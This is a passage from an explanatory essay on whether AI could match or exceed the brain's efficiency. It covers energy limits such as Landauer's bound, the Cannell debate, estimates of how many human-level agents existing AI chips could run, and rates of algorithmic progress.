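
| Flyer | First flight | Joules per kg-km | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wright Flyer | 1903 | 24,000 | 16,000–45,000 |
| Vickers Vimy, a bomber | 1917 | 5,900 | 4,000–12,000 |
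| Monarch butterfly | | 4,800 | 2,800–15,000 |
| P-51 Mustang, a fighter | 1940 | 2,600 | 2,000–4,000 |
| Airbus A320 | 1987 | 2,100 | 1,600–3,000 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 1988 | 1,600 | 1,200–2,600 |
| Wandering albatross | | 450 | 330–710 |
| Airbus Zephyr S, an unmanned solar aircraft | 2018 | 9 | |

Aircraft probably overtook the butterfly by 1940, but the 747-400, which came 85 years after the Wright brothers' first flight, is the first whose whole range of estimates lies below the butterfly's. Even this result is uncertain, because AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of monarch butterfly flight* describes the insect's figures as very rough. The albatross still beats the airliners, but it gets much of its lift from the wind, and the Zephyr gets its power from the sun. AI Impacts doesn't count energy from either source, so neither the albatross nor the Zephyr can be fairly compared with an aircraft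 that burns fuel.

The comparison also depends on the measure. If weight is ignored, a butterfly is far more efficient than a 747, because it flies about 350 kilometres on a kilojoule, while a 747 flies about two millimetres.

Photosynthesis was easier for engineers to beat, because crops store only 1% of sunlight, well below the theoretical ceiling of about 4.6% for most plants and 6% for plants such as maize. Charles Fritts's selenium cell converted about 1% in 1883, Bell Labs reached 6% with silicon in 1954, and today's solar cells reach 20%. But plants make fuel, whereas the electricity from a solar cell still has to be stored. In 2011 Robert Blankenship and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that the panels' electricity was used to make hydrogen. The panels were still more efficient over a whole year, although plants under ideal conditions came within a factor of two or three.

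Muscle turns about a quarter of the energy it takes from food into work. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 was less than 1% efficient, and engines didn't match muscle until Rudolf Diesel's reached 26% in 1897. Electric motors exceed 90%, but they run on electricity, and even the best gas-fired power stations lose about 40% of the energy in their fuel.

So engineers beat biology on the measures they cared about, after anything from a few decades to almost two centuries, but their machines lack abilities that living things need, such as growth and self-repair. These cases aren't a random sample, since people tend to remember the ones where machines won. Yudkowsky, quoted in Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, gives the counterexample of ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes most of a cell's fuel. It may be close to 100% efficient, which would leave engineers almost no room to improve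 its efficiency.

### Building something worse than a bird

The Wright Flyer flew even though it used about fifty times as much energy as an albatross to move the same weight the same distance. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, builds on this comparison in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021). He sees almost no value in the common argument that human-level AI is far off because nobody can reproduce some impressive feature of the brain, such as how little data it needs. His reason is that evolution would have made the brain complex and efficient even if a much simpler design could do the same work.

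Even if a simple network ten times the size of the brain, trained for ten times as long, could do everything people do, evolution wouldn't have produced it. A brain that size would need ten times the energy and wouldn't fit through the birth canal, and a childhood ten times as long would leave children vulnerable to predators for longer. Evolution would have added instincts and specialised circuits to save tissue and time, so the brain would look just as it does now, even though an AI company could build the simple network by buying more chips.

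Kokotajlo thinks the date of the first powered flight depended mainly on engines' power-to-weight ratio. In his data, engines matched bird muscle on this measure at about the time the Wright brothers flew. He thinks good ideas and careful experiments determined who flew first, but not in which decade. He proposes that the equivalent variables for AI are network size and training length. He calls the precedent weak evidence because it is only one case.

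He accepts that pointing to a missing ability can be a sound argument if the ability is both necessary and unlikely to arrive soon, and he sketches such an argument for data efficiency. But he suspects that in 1895 someone could have made an equally plausible case that aircraft needed a bird's energy efficiency.

Kokotajlo's reasoning supports the claim that an efficient algorithm exists, because evolution was under strong pressure to save energy. But it also makes that algorithm look harder to find. If evolution saved energy by adding many specialised circuits, the brain's efficiency may come from those circuits, and a simple core like the one Byrnes expects might work well only in a much larger network. Companies would also have less need to look for the algorithm. Airlines never had to match the albatross's efficiency, and an AI that used a thousand times the brain's computation could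 still be very profitable.

### The least energy a computation can use

Aircraft and engines can't tell us how much room there is above the brain. For energy, physics gives a partial answer. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing information has to produce heat. Suppose a memory cell holds either 0 or 1, and a computer resets it to 0 whatever it held before. Two possible states have become one, so the cell's entropy has fallen. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much, and they gain it as heat. The minimum is

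energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvin. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules.

Ordinary arithmetic erases bits. If a chip multiplies two 8-bit numbers and keeps only an 8-bit result, 16 bits go in and 8 come out. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough note from a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, assumes about 10 erased bits per FLOP. Given the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, that sets a ceiling of 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. At the central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s on twenty watts, the brain achieves 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, about 600,000 times less. Yudkowsky estimated a similar gap, a factor of half a million, and attributed it to the thousands of ions that neurons have to pump back after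 each spike.

The limit applies only to computers that erase information. A reversible computer would keep enough information to run every step backwards, so in principle it could use less energy, but nobody has built a practical one.

### Cannell's case that the brain is near its limit

In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell argues that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the best that any conventional computer of its size could do. He thinks such a machine can't get near Landauer's minimum energy, because a switch that uses only that much gives the wrong answer about half the time. By his calculation, errors fall to about 1% at five times the minimum, and reliable switches need about fifty times the minimum.

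He then adds the energy used by wiring. In his model, a wire is a row of tiles about a nanometre long, and sending a bit along it uses one switch's worth of energy at every tile. The brain's axons and dendrites would therefore need at least 0.1 to 1 watt.

Synapses need about as much power again. Cannell treats a synapse as an analogue multiplier, which represents a number by how many charged particles cross a membrane. The particles arrive at random, so a count of N varies by about √N. A synapse with 8-bit precision must distinguish 256 levels, which takes around 256², or 65,000, particles. Cannell puts the figure at about 100,000, which means the brain's synapses would need another 0.1 to 1 watt. His minimum for the whole brain is 0.2 to 2 watts, and he assumes it uses 10 watts, so by his figures the brain uses 5 to 50 times the minimum.

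The same reasoning explains why brains are slow. Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, a million times slower than a chip's clock. Cannell calculates that a machine with as many synapses as the brain, all working at once, would use 10 kilowatts at a thousand times the brain's speed and 10 megawatts at a million times.

He cares about this because it affects how much AI could improve after it matches people. If the brain were six orders of magnitude below the practical limit, chips could keep improving for decades past that point, and an AI that designed chips might make those improvements in a short time. If the brain is already near the limit, most of that improvement isn't possible.

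### What his critics dispute

In April 2023 *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* challenged each of these energy requirements. A careful design can recover most of the energy that holds a bit steady, so reliability doesn't have to raise the minimum fiftyfold. A machine can also multiply digitally instead of with noisy particles, and the minimum energy for a digital 8-bit multiplication is nearly 20,000 times lower than Cannell's analogue figure. Moving a bit has no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

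Cannell replied that he meant conventional computers, the only kind people know how to build, and agreed that he should say so more consistently. This is a large concession if the claim is about physics, but a much smaller one if it is about chips built in the next decade or two.

A prize contest that year drew more than 100 technical comments. The *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* quotes Byrnes, one of the four winners, who rejected the model of wires as tiles. When a chip raises the voltage at one end of a short wire, the voltage rises almost simultaneously along the whole wire. Neighbouring nanometres of the wire never hold different bits, so the chip spends no energy copying a bit from one to the next.

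Another entry checked the model against a real cable. Cannell's lowest figure for sending a bit one millimetre is about 10 femtojoules (10^−14 joules), but the entry calculated that a 100-metre coaxial cable carrying a 5-gigahertz signal loses less than 0.1 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. This shows that Cannell's minimum isn't a law of physics, though the cable is more than two centimetres thick, so the tiny wires on a chip might not do as well. The organiser, who had once given a talk on Cannell's ideas, ended up much more sceptical of them.

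Physicists whom Carlsmith consulted had earlier doubted that the brain is close to the limits of efficiency. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020) records Riedel's view that the brain's computation is very unlikely to be anywhere near Landauer's limit. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020), Wolpert similarly says that axons use very complicated machinery to send a single bit.

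Most of the disagreement comes down to the assumed minimum cost of one multiplication:

| Assumed minimum for an 8-bit multiplication | Joules | Power for 10^15 per second | Brain's 20 watts as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten erased bits at Landauer's limit | 3 × 10^−20 | 0.00003 watts | 600,000 |
| Cannell's analogue multiplier | 10^−15 | 1 watt | 20 |

The critics are right about the physical limit, but forecasts of what chips will achieve in practice differ widely. Cannell relies on an estimate that chips at the end of Moore's Law will be only about three times as energy-efficient as those of 2021. Forethought cites an Epoch AI estimate that current technology has room for a 200-fold improvement. That would raise Forethought's figure for today's chips from 10^13 to 2 × 10^15 FLOP per joule, forty times the brain's central figure. The brain would still be more efficient if it performs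 10^17 FLOP/s.

Whichever forecast is right, the effect on AI may be small. In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, Byrnes says he didn't think the dispute directly mattered for the risk from AI. One reason, given by a reader of *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, is that a superintelligence could simply use a brain the size of a factory.

### How much better could the software be?

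Landauer's limit applies to individual operations, and a learner could use those operations well or badly. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, another Forethought paper, estimate how far learning itself could improve. They start with the 10^24 FLOP of a human lifetime and list ways to get more out of it:

| Source of improvement | Gain |
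|---|---|
| The brain sees too little data for its size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Little of a person's experience is relevant to the job | 3 to 10 times |
| People learn from poor material | 3 to 300 times |
| Biology constrains the brain's algorithm | 3 to 100 times |
| Some people's brains are much better than others' | 3 to 10 times |
| Evolution may have missed better learning rules | 3 to 30 times |
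| People have to coordinate through language | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplied together, these give 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden suspect that some of them overlap, so they lower the top of the range to 10. They admit to "a fair amount of guesswork".

Only the first row has a detailed calculation behind it. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that LLMs make the best use of computation when they train on about 20 tokens per parameter. If a synapse counts as a parameter and a second of experience as a token, the brain has one token for every 100,000 parameters. By that standard, it is far too large for the amount of data it trains on. Tamay Besiroglu calculated for the paper that a smaller network trained on more data would match the brain's performance with 4.5 orders of magnitude less computation.

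This assumes that brains learn the way LLMs do. Given the brain's figures, Chinchilla's formula predicts that a brain would perform like a model with roughly 250 million parameters trained on 8 billion tokens. GPT-2, released in 2019, was about six times that size, and people are far more capable than GPT-2. The brain evidently learns much more from each second of experience than the formula allows. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the best balance for a brain may be completely different. More data would probably still help, since lifespan limits how much data a brain gets, but the size of the gain is unknown.

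The other six rows supply nearly three of the four orders of magnitude at the bottom of the range, and nine of the fourteen at the top. Some have good reasons behind them, but there is no way to measure the gain. For example, the brain can't reuse one set of weights in many places, as transformers do, and its signals travel slowly. But chips have their own constraints, such as slow access to memory, and evolution had a very long time to fit the brain's algorithm to its hardware. The row on differences between people rests on a rough estimate that doubling the computation in a lifetime adds 30 IQ points. A tenfold increase would then add 100 points, well beyond the range anyone has tested. The row on coordination is about what groups can achieve, so it doesn't belong in an estimate of how efficiently one mind learns.

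The evidence for efficiency gains of 4 orders of magnitude beyond the brain is weak, and the evidence for 10 is weaker. Davidson and Houlden point out that gains this large would exceed anything on record. Their best example is a 100-fold fall over three years in the computation needed to match GPT-2. Still, it would be surprising if no improvement on the brain were possible, since better teaching material alone helps people learn faster.

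Davidson and Houlden's estimate of ten orders of magnitude means that the 10^24 FLOP of a human lifetime could produce a far more capable system. They do not claim that a human-level AI could be trained with ten orders of magnitude less compute, which would be 10^14 FLOP, or about a second's work for a gaming GPU. They think there is much less room to reduce the computation while keeping ability at the human level, and running AGI on a few cheap chips depends on that kind of reduction.

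### Energy per operation and capability per operation

Cannell's main calculation and Forethought's estimate concern different quantities. What a mind achieves with a joule is the product of the two:

capability per joule = operations per joule × capability per operation

The brain could be close to the practical limit on how efficiently it performs each operation but far from the limit on how few operations it needs for a task. Long multiplication on paper is an extreme example, because perfect synapses would make each of the brain's operations more efficient, but the method would still need just as many of them. Cannell accepts that the brain's circuits are probably inefficient at tasks like this, which evolution never selected for.

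He does think the brain is efficient at older tasks, and here the two views conflict. His best evidence comes from vision. People can recognise complex scenes in 100 milliseconds to a second, and a step in the cortex takes about 10 milliseconds, so the brain needs only a dozen to a hundred steps in sequence. That is impressively fast, but billions of neurons work in parallel at each step, so the total number of operations may still be large. An algorithm can often use fewer operations by taking more steps in sequence. Neurons are too slow to take thousands of steps in a second, but chips aren't, so machines may be able to use some efficient algorithms that evolution could never have used.

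Cannell also argues that deep learning and the brain have converged on similar solutions. This is weaker evidence, because both solutions could be far from the best possible ones. In his discussion with critics, he called his case about software "softer and less quantitative" than his case about hardware.

Even if Cannell is right about both, people could still build something as efficient as the brain. He estimates that if we knew the brain's remaining secrets, we could train a brain-sized model in about a month for around $1 million, and run about 1,000 copies of it on the same number of GPUs.

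## How many human-level agents could existing chips run?

Scaling Cannell's 1,000 copies on 1,000 GPUs up to every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 would give about 20 million copies. That number depends on a brain estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s and on agents that share one memory. Under other assumptions, the same chips could run anywhere from about twenty agents to billions.

### The installed chips

AI chips differ in speed, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts them in H100-equivalents, the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second divided by the number for an H100. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as 2.3 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that roughly 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Installing chips takes time, so perhaps 12 to 16 million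 of these were running by then.

Epoch AI finds that the chip capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, cumulative sales would have passed 30 million by the middle of 2026. In *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues report a projection of about 200 million by the end of 2028.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of this capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents and Meta 2.3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Anthropic at least a million and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Google's AI laboratory gets only part of its parent's chips, because Google also rents them to customers and uses them for products such as search. Epoch AI's *Introducing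 the AI Chip Users explorer* puts the laboratory's share at between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

### Dividing by the brain estimate

An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, so 20 million of them perform 2 × 10^22. Dividing by an estimate of the brain's computation gives a population of agents that think at human speed:

| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | All AI chips (20 million) | Google's chips (5 million) | OpenAI's chips (1.7 million) |
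|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 2 billion | 500 million | 170 million |
| 10^14 | 200 million | 50 million | 17 million |
| 10^15 | 20 million | 5 million | 1.7 million |
| 10^17 | 200,000 | 50,000 | 17,000 |
| 10^21 | 20 | 5 | 1 |

Using 8-bit numbers would roughly double the number of agents in every row, and the chips sold in the first half of 2026 would add about 50% more. Both corrections are tiny compared with the uncertainty about how much compute it takes to match the brain, which changes the number of agents by a factor of 100 million between the top and bottom rows. Carlsmith thinks the bottom row is unlikely, but his main range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s still allows anywhere from 200,000 to 2 billion agents.

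The second row uses Byrnes's upper limit for the brain, and its result is consistent with the hundreds of millions of AGIs he expects in *Foom & Doom 1*. He cares about the number because it affects whether AGIs could survive without people. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he imagines one AGI controlling a robot that builds a second robot from salvaged car parts, and the two then build more. He concedes that this would not work if controlling each robot took 10,000 high-end GPUs. At that rate, all the chips in the table could run only 2,000 agents.

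In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected that the computers used to train a very capable model could later run millions of instances of it, on clusters of the size projected for about 2027. This method doesn't rely on the brain and works for any type of AI, but it assumes that a model needing little enough compute to run in the millions will be able to do the work.

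### A brain's worth of memory

All these divisions assume that a chip can run at full speed. But what the agent knows also has to fit in memory, and an H100 has only 80 gigabytes. If an AGI needed one byte for each of the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, it would need 100 to 1,000 terabytes, or the memory of 1,250 to 12,500 H100s.

If every H100-equivalent had 80 gigabytes of memory, the world's AI chips would have about 1.6 million terabytes in total, enough for 1,600 to 16,000 agents, each with its own weights. So at the central estimate of the brain's computation, the chips can do enough arithmetic for 20 million separate agents but have enough memory for at most 16,000.

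Byrnes thinks an AGI would need far less memory than this, partly because the brain has to store the same thing many times. The primary visual cortex has hundreds of thousands of small patches, and each has to learn to detect edges separately because the patches can't share weights as a convolutional network does. He suggests that if the brain needs one fact in 1,000 different calculations, it may need 1,000 synapses to store it.

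At his first estimate of 10 gigabytes per agent, an H100 could hold eight separate agents, and the world's chips could hold about 160 million. At his later figure of 100 gigabytes, the world's chips could hold 16 million, so reaching his hundreds of millions would require agents to share memory. He says one of the more likely ways he could be wrong is that an AGI needs 10 to 100 terabytes, in which case the chips could hold 16,000 to 160,000 separate agents.

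The amount and speed of memory already matter a great deal for running LLMs. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares that growth, for agent workloads, with a 2.6-fold rise in raw 8-bit computing power. According to a Russian account, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), each agent in the workload has 262,000 tokens of stored context and about 1,000 new tokens per request. On that workload, Nvidia's GB300 has eight times the calculated capacity of the older H200, a much larger lead than it has in operations per second. The calculation is optimistic, since the GB300 delivered only about half the predicted output in a test with a real model.

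### One set of weights for many agents

Cannell's copies avoid this limit by sharing one set of weights. Each GPU holds a thousandth of the network and processes that part for all 1,000 copies. This averages one agent per GPU, the same result as dividing compute by 10^15 FLOP/s. The 20 million agents would consist of about 20,000 groups, each with 1,000 copies of one mind.

AI companies already serve LLMs this way. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the example of Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The weights take up 500 gigabytes, and the rack needs 0.87 milliseconds to read them from memory each time it produces the next token. It can use that one reading for every user at once. Each extra user adds only about 0.0005 milliseconds, the time it takes to read the record of that user's conversation, until the rack has about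 870 users and its arithmetic units are fully busy.

If each user needed a separately trained version of the model, the rack's 13.4 terabytes of memory would hold only 26 of them.

### When each agent keeps learning

Sharing works because the copies have the same weights. But people have an important advantage over LLMs in learning on the job, and a thousand agents learning a thousand different jobs would soon need different weights. Developers have at least three ways to deal with this.

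The simplest way to give each agent its own memory is to leave the weights alone and let it keep notes in its context, as today's LLM agents do. But chips produce fewer tokens as the notes grow. Epoch AI estimates that the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's computing power, could together produce 20 billion tokens a second if each request came with 8,000 tokens of context. With 128,000 tokens of context, they could produce only 500 million, a fortieth as many. Even that context is only about the length of a novel, and holds far less than a person learns in a career.

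Developers could also merge what all the copies learn into the shared weights. Each agent would then benefit from the experience of the other 999, which no human worker can do. But the copies could never specialise much, and what one learned while working for a bank might reach the copy at a rival bank. If the agents learned by backpropagation, which takes about three times as much compute as running them without learning, the chips could run about 7 million agents instead of 20 million. The estimate of the brain's compute is supposed to include learning already, so a learning method closer to the brain's might add less compute.

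A compromise is to share most of the weights and store each agent's changes separately. Byrnes's figures suggest that these changes could be small. He calculates that a person storing 100 bits a second for 25 years would accumulate 10 gigabytes, and he thinks even that rate may be too high. At that rate, one agent would store about 0.4 gigabytes a year, and 1,000 agents would store about 400 gigabytes, less than half a percent of the size of a 100-terabyte network.

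This is the most promising of the three for a large population, but an agent may need far more storage while it is learning than its finished knowledge takes up. If each agent had to change 1% of a 100-terabyte network, its changes would take up a terabyte. The changes for 1,000 agents would then take up 1,000 terabytes, ten times the size of the network they share.

### The agents running today

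The number of agents that AI companies run can be roughly estimated from the number of tokens they process, which they publish more readily. According to Epoch AI, Google recently reported processing 1.2 billion tokens a second, and the research group Exponential View estimates about 5 billion a second for all providers. Most of these are tokens that the models read. If they read eight for every one they write, they write about 560 million a second. At 35 tokens a second for each user, that is 16 million streams of text at once.

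That is close to the 20 million human-level agents at the central estimate, but most of these streams are ordinary chats and search summaries. The streams at Meta are more like work. Its 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which Epoch AI converts into roughly a million written tokens per employee per day. At 35 tokens a second, that equals one agent per employee writing for about eight hours a day.

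These numbers also show that the installed chips are not sitting idle. Epoch AI thinks that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the chips' capacity to produce them grows 3.4-fold. Other chips choose what people see on Instagram, or belong to companies that don't develop frontier models. Someone who found a better algorithm would have to outbid all these users or persuade them to switch. (The next section covers whether the population would appear all at once.)

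### Speed and useful work

A count of human-level agents assumes that each one thinks as fast as a person. The same computation could run a tenth as many agents at ten times the speed, which would be better for many jobs because one fast worker doesn't have to communicate with nine others.

A brain-sized agent's speed also depends on memory. A rack of GB200 chips can read its entire memory about 43 times a second, whereas the cortex takes about 100 steps a second. A network that filled the memory and needed every weight at every step would therefore run at less than half the brain's speed. Skipping silent connections would help, as would spreading the weights over more chips, though those chips would have to exchange more signals. Cannell concludes that a million GPUs would give a million agents at about human speed, rather than a thousand agents that think a thousand times faster. If Byrnes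 is right that an AGI needs only 10 to 100 gigabytes, much faster agents look feasible.

Even at human speed, an agent could work more hours than a person. A full-time employee works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so 20 million agents running nonstop would work as many hours as about 88 million full-time employees.

But hours and headcounts are poor measures of what the agents would get done. People speak at about three tokens a second, so the 20 billion tokens that Epoch AI thinks those Nvidia chips could produce each second equal the speech of more than six billion people, yet the chips don't do the work of six billion people. Even human-level agents could waste much of their effort, because copies of one mind tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. The millionth copy working on a problem would probably add much less than the tenth. Adding agents also can't speed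 up some work, such as a clinical trial that has to follow its patients for five years.

The hourly cost of an agent may matter more than the number of agents that could run. Byrnes noted in 2023 that anyone could rent eight connected A100 GPUs for less than $10 an hour. He argued that this would buy an hour of a mind like von Neumann's even if he had underestimated the computation by a factor of ten, and that being able to hire any number of such minds at that price would transform the world.

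## Would brain-level efficiency arrive gradually or suddenly?

AI developers need less computation each year to reach a given level of ability, and that trend might gradually lead to brain-level efficiency. Brain-level efficiency might also come suddenly from one discovery, with few useful versions before it. People would have more time to prepare if the price of capable AI fell over several years than if it fell all at once.

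### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers measure algorithmic progress as the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability. If one model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train and an equally capable one took 3 × 10^24 a year later, progress was threefold. Better training data also reduces the compute needed, so Epoch AI now prefers the term "software progress".

One way to estimate the rate is to plot how much compute successive models used to reach a given level of ability. Public data are so sparse that comparing just two models can give an absurd result. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. At that pace, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year.

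Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took a statistical approach. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of ability, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then assumed that

ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much a model gains from extra compute, and b is the quality of its algorithm and data. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes that Meta trained with the same recipe, and it averages 0.168 over three generations of Llama models. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Matching a year's gain with compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much compute.

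This estimate is very sensitive to k. Using only Llama 2 gives a factor of 4 per year, and using only Llama 3.1 gives 20. With statistical error included, the range is 1 (no progress) to 50.

Epoch AI's best-known estimate, from 2024, is a 3-fold gain in compute efficiency a year, with an interval of 1.5 to 64. In December 2025, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns about superintelligent AI, estimated a 16- to 60-fold gain a year for catch-up progress, which is how fast developers reduce the compute needed for an ability that a leading model already has. Catching up is easier than leading, partly because a developer can train a small model on a larger one's output, a method called distillation. The usual count leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with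 3% of the training compute.

### Closing a 500-fold gap

If brains perform 10^15 FLOP/s, Grok 4's training took 500 times as much computation as a human upbringing. The time needed to close that gap is

years = ln(500) ÷ ln(yearly rate)

The gap would close in 5.7 years if efficiency improved 3-fold a year, and in 3.5 years if it improved 6-fold. At the catch-up rates of 16-fold and 60-fold a year, it would close in 2.2 and 1.5 years. Counting from Grok 4's release in July 2025, these estimates range from early 2027 to early 2031.

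The calculation makes several assumptions:

- The brain estimate is right. At 10^13 FLOP/s the gap is 50,000-fold, and closing it at 3 times a year takes almost ten years.
- The trend continues, and it is as fast for training runs of 10^24 FLOP as for the much larger ones at the frontier.
- A developer could get the whole gain without a larger model to learn from.
- Grok 4 is a fair stand-in for a human adult.

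The last assumption is the weakest. The result is a date by which someone could train a model as good as Grok 4 with one lifetime's compute, but Grok 4 can't do everything an adult can. Still, part of the trend is already visible at this scale. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3, roughly a third of a lifetime's worth, and scores far higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

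### What the progress consists of

The yearly rate helps predict brain-level efficiency only if it comes from better ways of learning. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training small networks with and without the main innovations from 2012 to 2023. Together, the innovations made training only 7.9 times more efficient, whereas an earlier study had estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient over that period. Multiplying the individual gains would have predicted a 21.7-fold gain, so the improvements partly overlap.

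Gundlach and colleagues found most of the unexplained gain by training larger networks. A transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM, an older type of network, to reach one level of accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. They extrapolated this widening advantage to the training runs of 2023, at about 10^22 FLOP, and got a factor of 352. They attributed another factor of 3.7 to the Chinchilla study, which corrected how developers divide compute between bigger networks and more data, and 2.6 to everything else. Multiplied together, these factors give a gain of about 3,360 times, or 2.1 times a year. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

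Algorithms like these are scale-dependent, meaning their advantage grows with compute. As a result, measured progress can continue even when nobody is inventing anything. If a company had adopted the transformer in 2018 and then only bought more chips, its algorithm would have seemed to improve every year compared with an LSTM.

Closing the gap with the brain means reducing compute from 5 × 10^26 FLOP to 10^24, and an algorithm whose advantage depends on scale would lose some of it on the way. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, algorithms improved only about 20-fold over the period, less than chips did. But a lifetime's compute is far higher than that, and their experiments used networks of at most 29 million parameters, so they had to extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which uses figures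 from an earlier version of the Gundlach paper, estimates that progress would have been about half as fast with compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP. Nearly all of that remaining progress came from the switch to transformers.

Better data explains much of the rest. Beren Millidge makes this case in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, and Patel and Han (2026) tested it in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They trained small models on combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Using both reduced it 15-fold over six years, or about 1.57-fold a year, well below the 44-fold expected from multiplying the separate gains. Patel and Han warn that careful data selection may matter less for large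 models, which can train on a lot of poor text without harm.

Better training data saves AI companies compute, but it improves what models learn from more than how efficiently they learn. Developers also got most of these savings by filtering the same stock of web pages, and that can't keep producing gains indefinitely.

### Byrnes's count

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) argues that, apart from the transformer, core learning algorithms have improved less than tenfold since 2018. Byrnes attributes a factor of two or three to mixture-of-experts networks, which use only part of the network for each token. He attributes a factor of less than 1.5 to five other well-known refinements together, and allows another factor of two for tricks that Gundlach and colleagues didn't cover. The combined improvement is about 30% a year.

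Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, an open project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, while training nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware could account for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, engineering for particular chips for 2.5 and better data for 8. These multiply to 600, but he chose them to fit, so the check shows only that his account is possible.

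Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about 4-fold a year. Byrnes suspects that this counts some gains twice. For example, a company might buy more chips, see the share of their capacity doing useful work fall from 60% to 40%, and then restore it to 60% with better programming. The programming looks like a 1.5-fold improvement, but the company has already counted the extra chips at full value. Byrnes has never trained an LLM and says he feels odd correcting someone who has.

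| What the estimate counts | Yearly rate | Years to close a 500-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithms since 2018 | 1.3 | 24 |
| Public recipes and data, tested on small models | 1.57 | 14 |
| Known innovations, extrapolated to 2023 training runs | 2.1 | 8 |
| Language models, 2012–2023 | 3 | 5.7 |
| Leading models on combined benchmarks | 6 | 3.5 |

The rows measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. None of them fully counts improvements made after the main phase of training, such as teaching models to reason at length before they answer, which Epoch AI's researchers estimate is equivalent to roughly a tenfold increase in training compute. Including these improvements, Epoch AI's review gives a rough guess of about tenfold progress a year, with an 80% chance that the figure is between 2 and 50.

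If Byrnes's row is the relevant one, gradual improvement of LLMs won't reach the brain's efficiency soon, and closing the gap will require a different kind of algorithm. He also takes the small total as support for a sudden arrival. He thinks researchers quickly get close to the best a given type of machine learning can do, so a new type would mature quickly too.

Small gains since 2018 don't show that transformers are near their ceiling, because we would also see small gains if large improvements remained but were hard to find. Byrnes believes that an algorithm a thousand times more efficient exists. He would call it a new paradigm rather than an improvement to an old one, so his evidence depends on how he separates the two. He describes the LLM case as fairly weak evidence either way.

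### Byrnes and Greenblatt

Byrnes argues that the arrival would be sudden, mainly because he thinks going from the first impressive brain-like system to superintelligence will take only 0 to 30 person-years of work. He reads *AI 2027*, a widely discussed 2025 forecast, as implying millions of person-years for the same step.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, objected in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*. He agrees that AI could end up far more capable than people, but he expects worse versions of any new algorithm to come first. An early version might need 1,000 times a human lifetime's compute to match top experts. At the central estimate of lifetime compute, that is 10^27 FLOP, twice what was used to train Grok 4, so only the richest companies could train it. It would already be better than people at some tasks, and companies would probably combine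 it with LLMs. He therefore expects AI to do much of AI research on large clusters well before anyone gets AI down to the single gaming GPU Byrnes describes.

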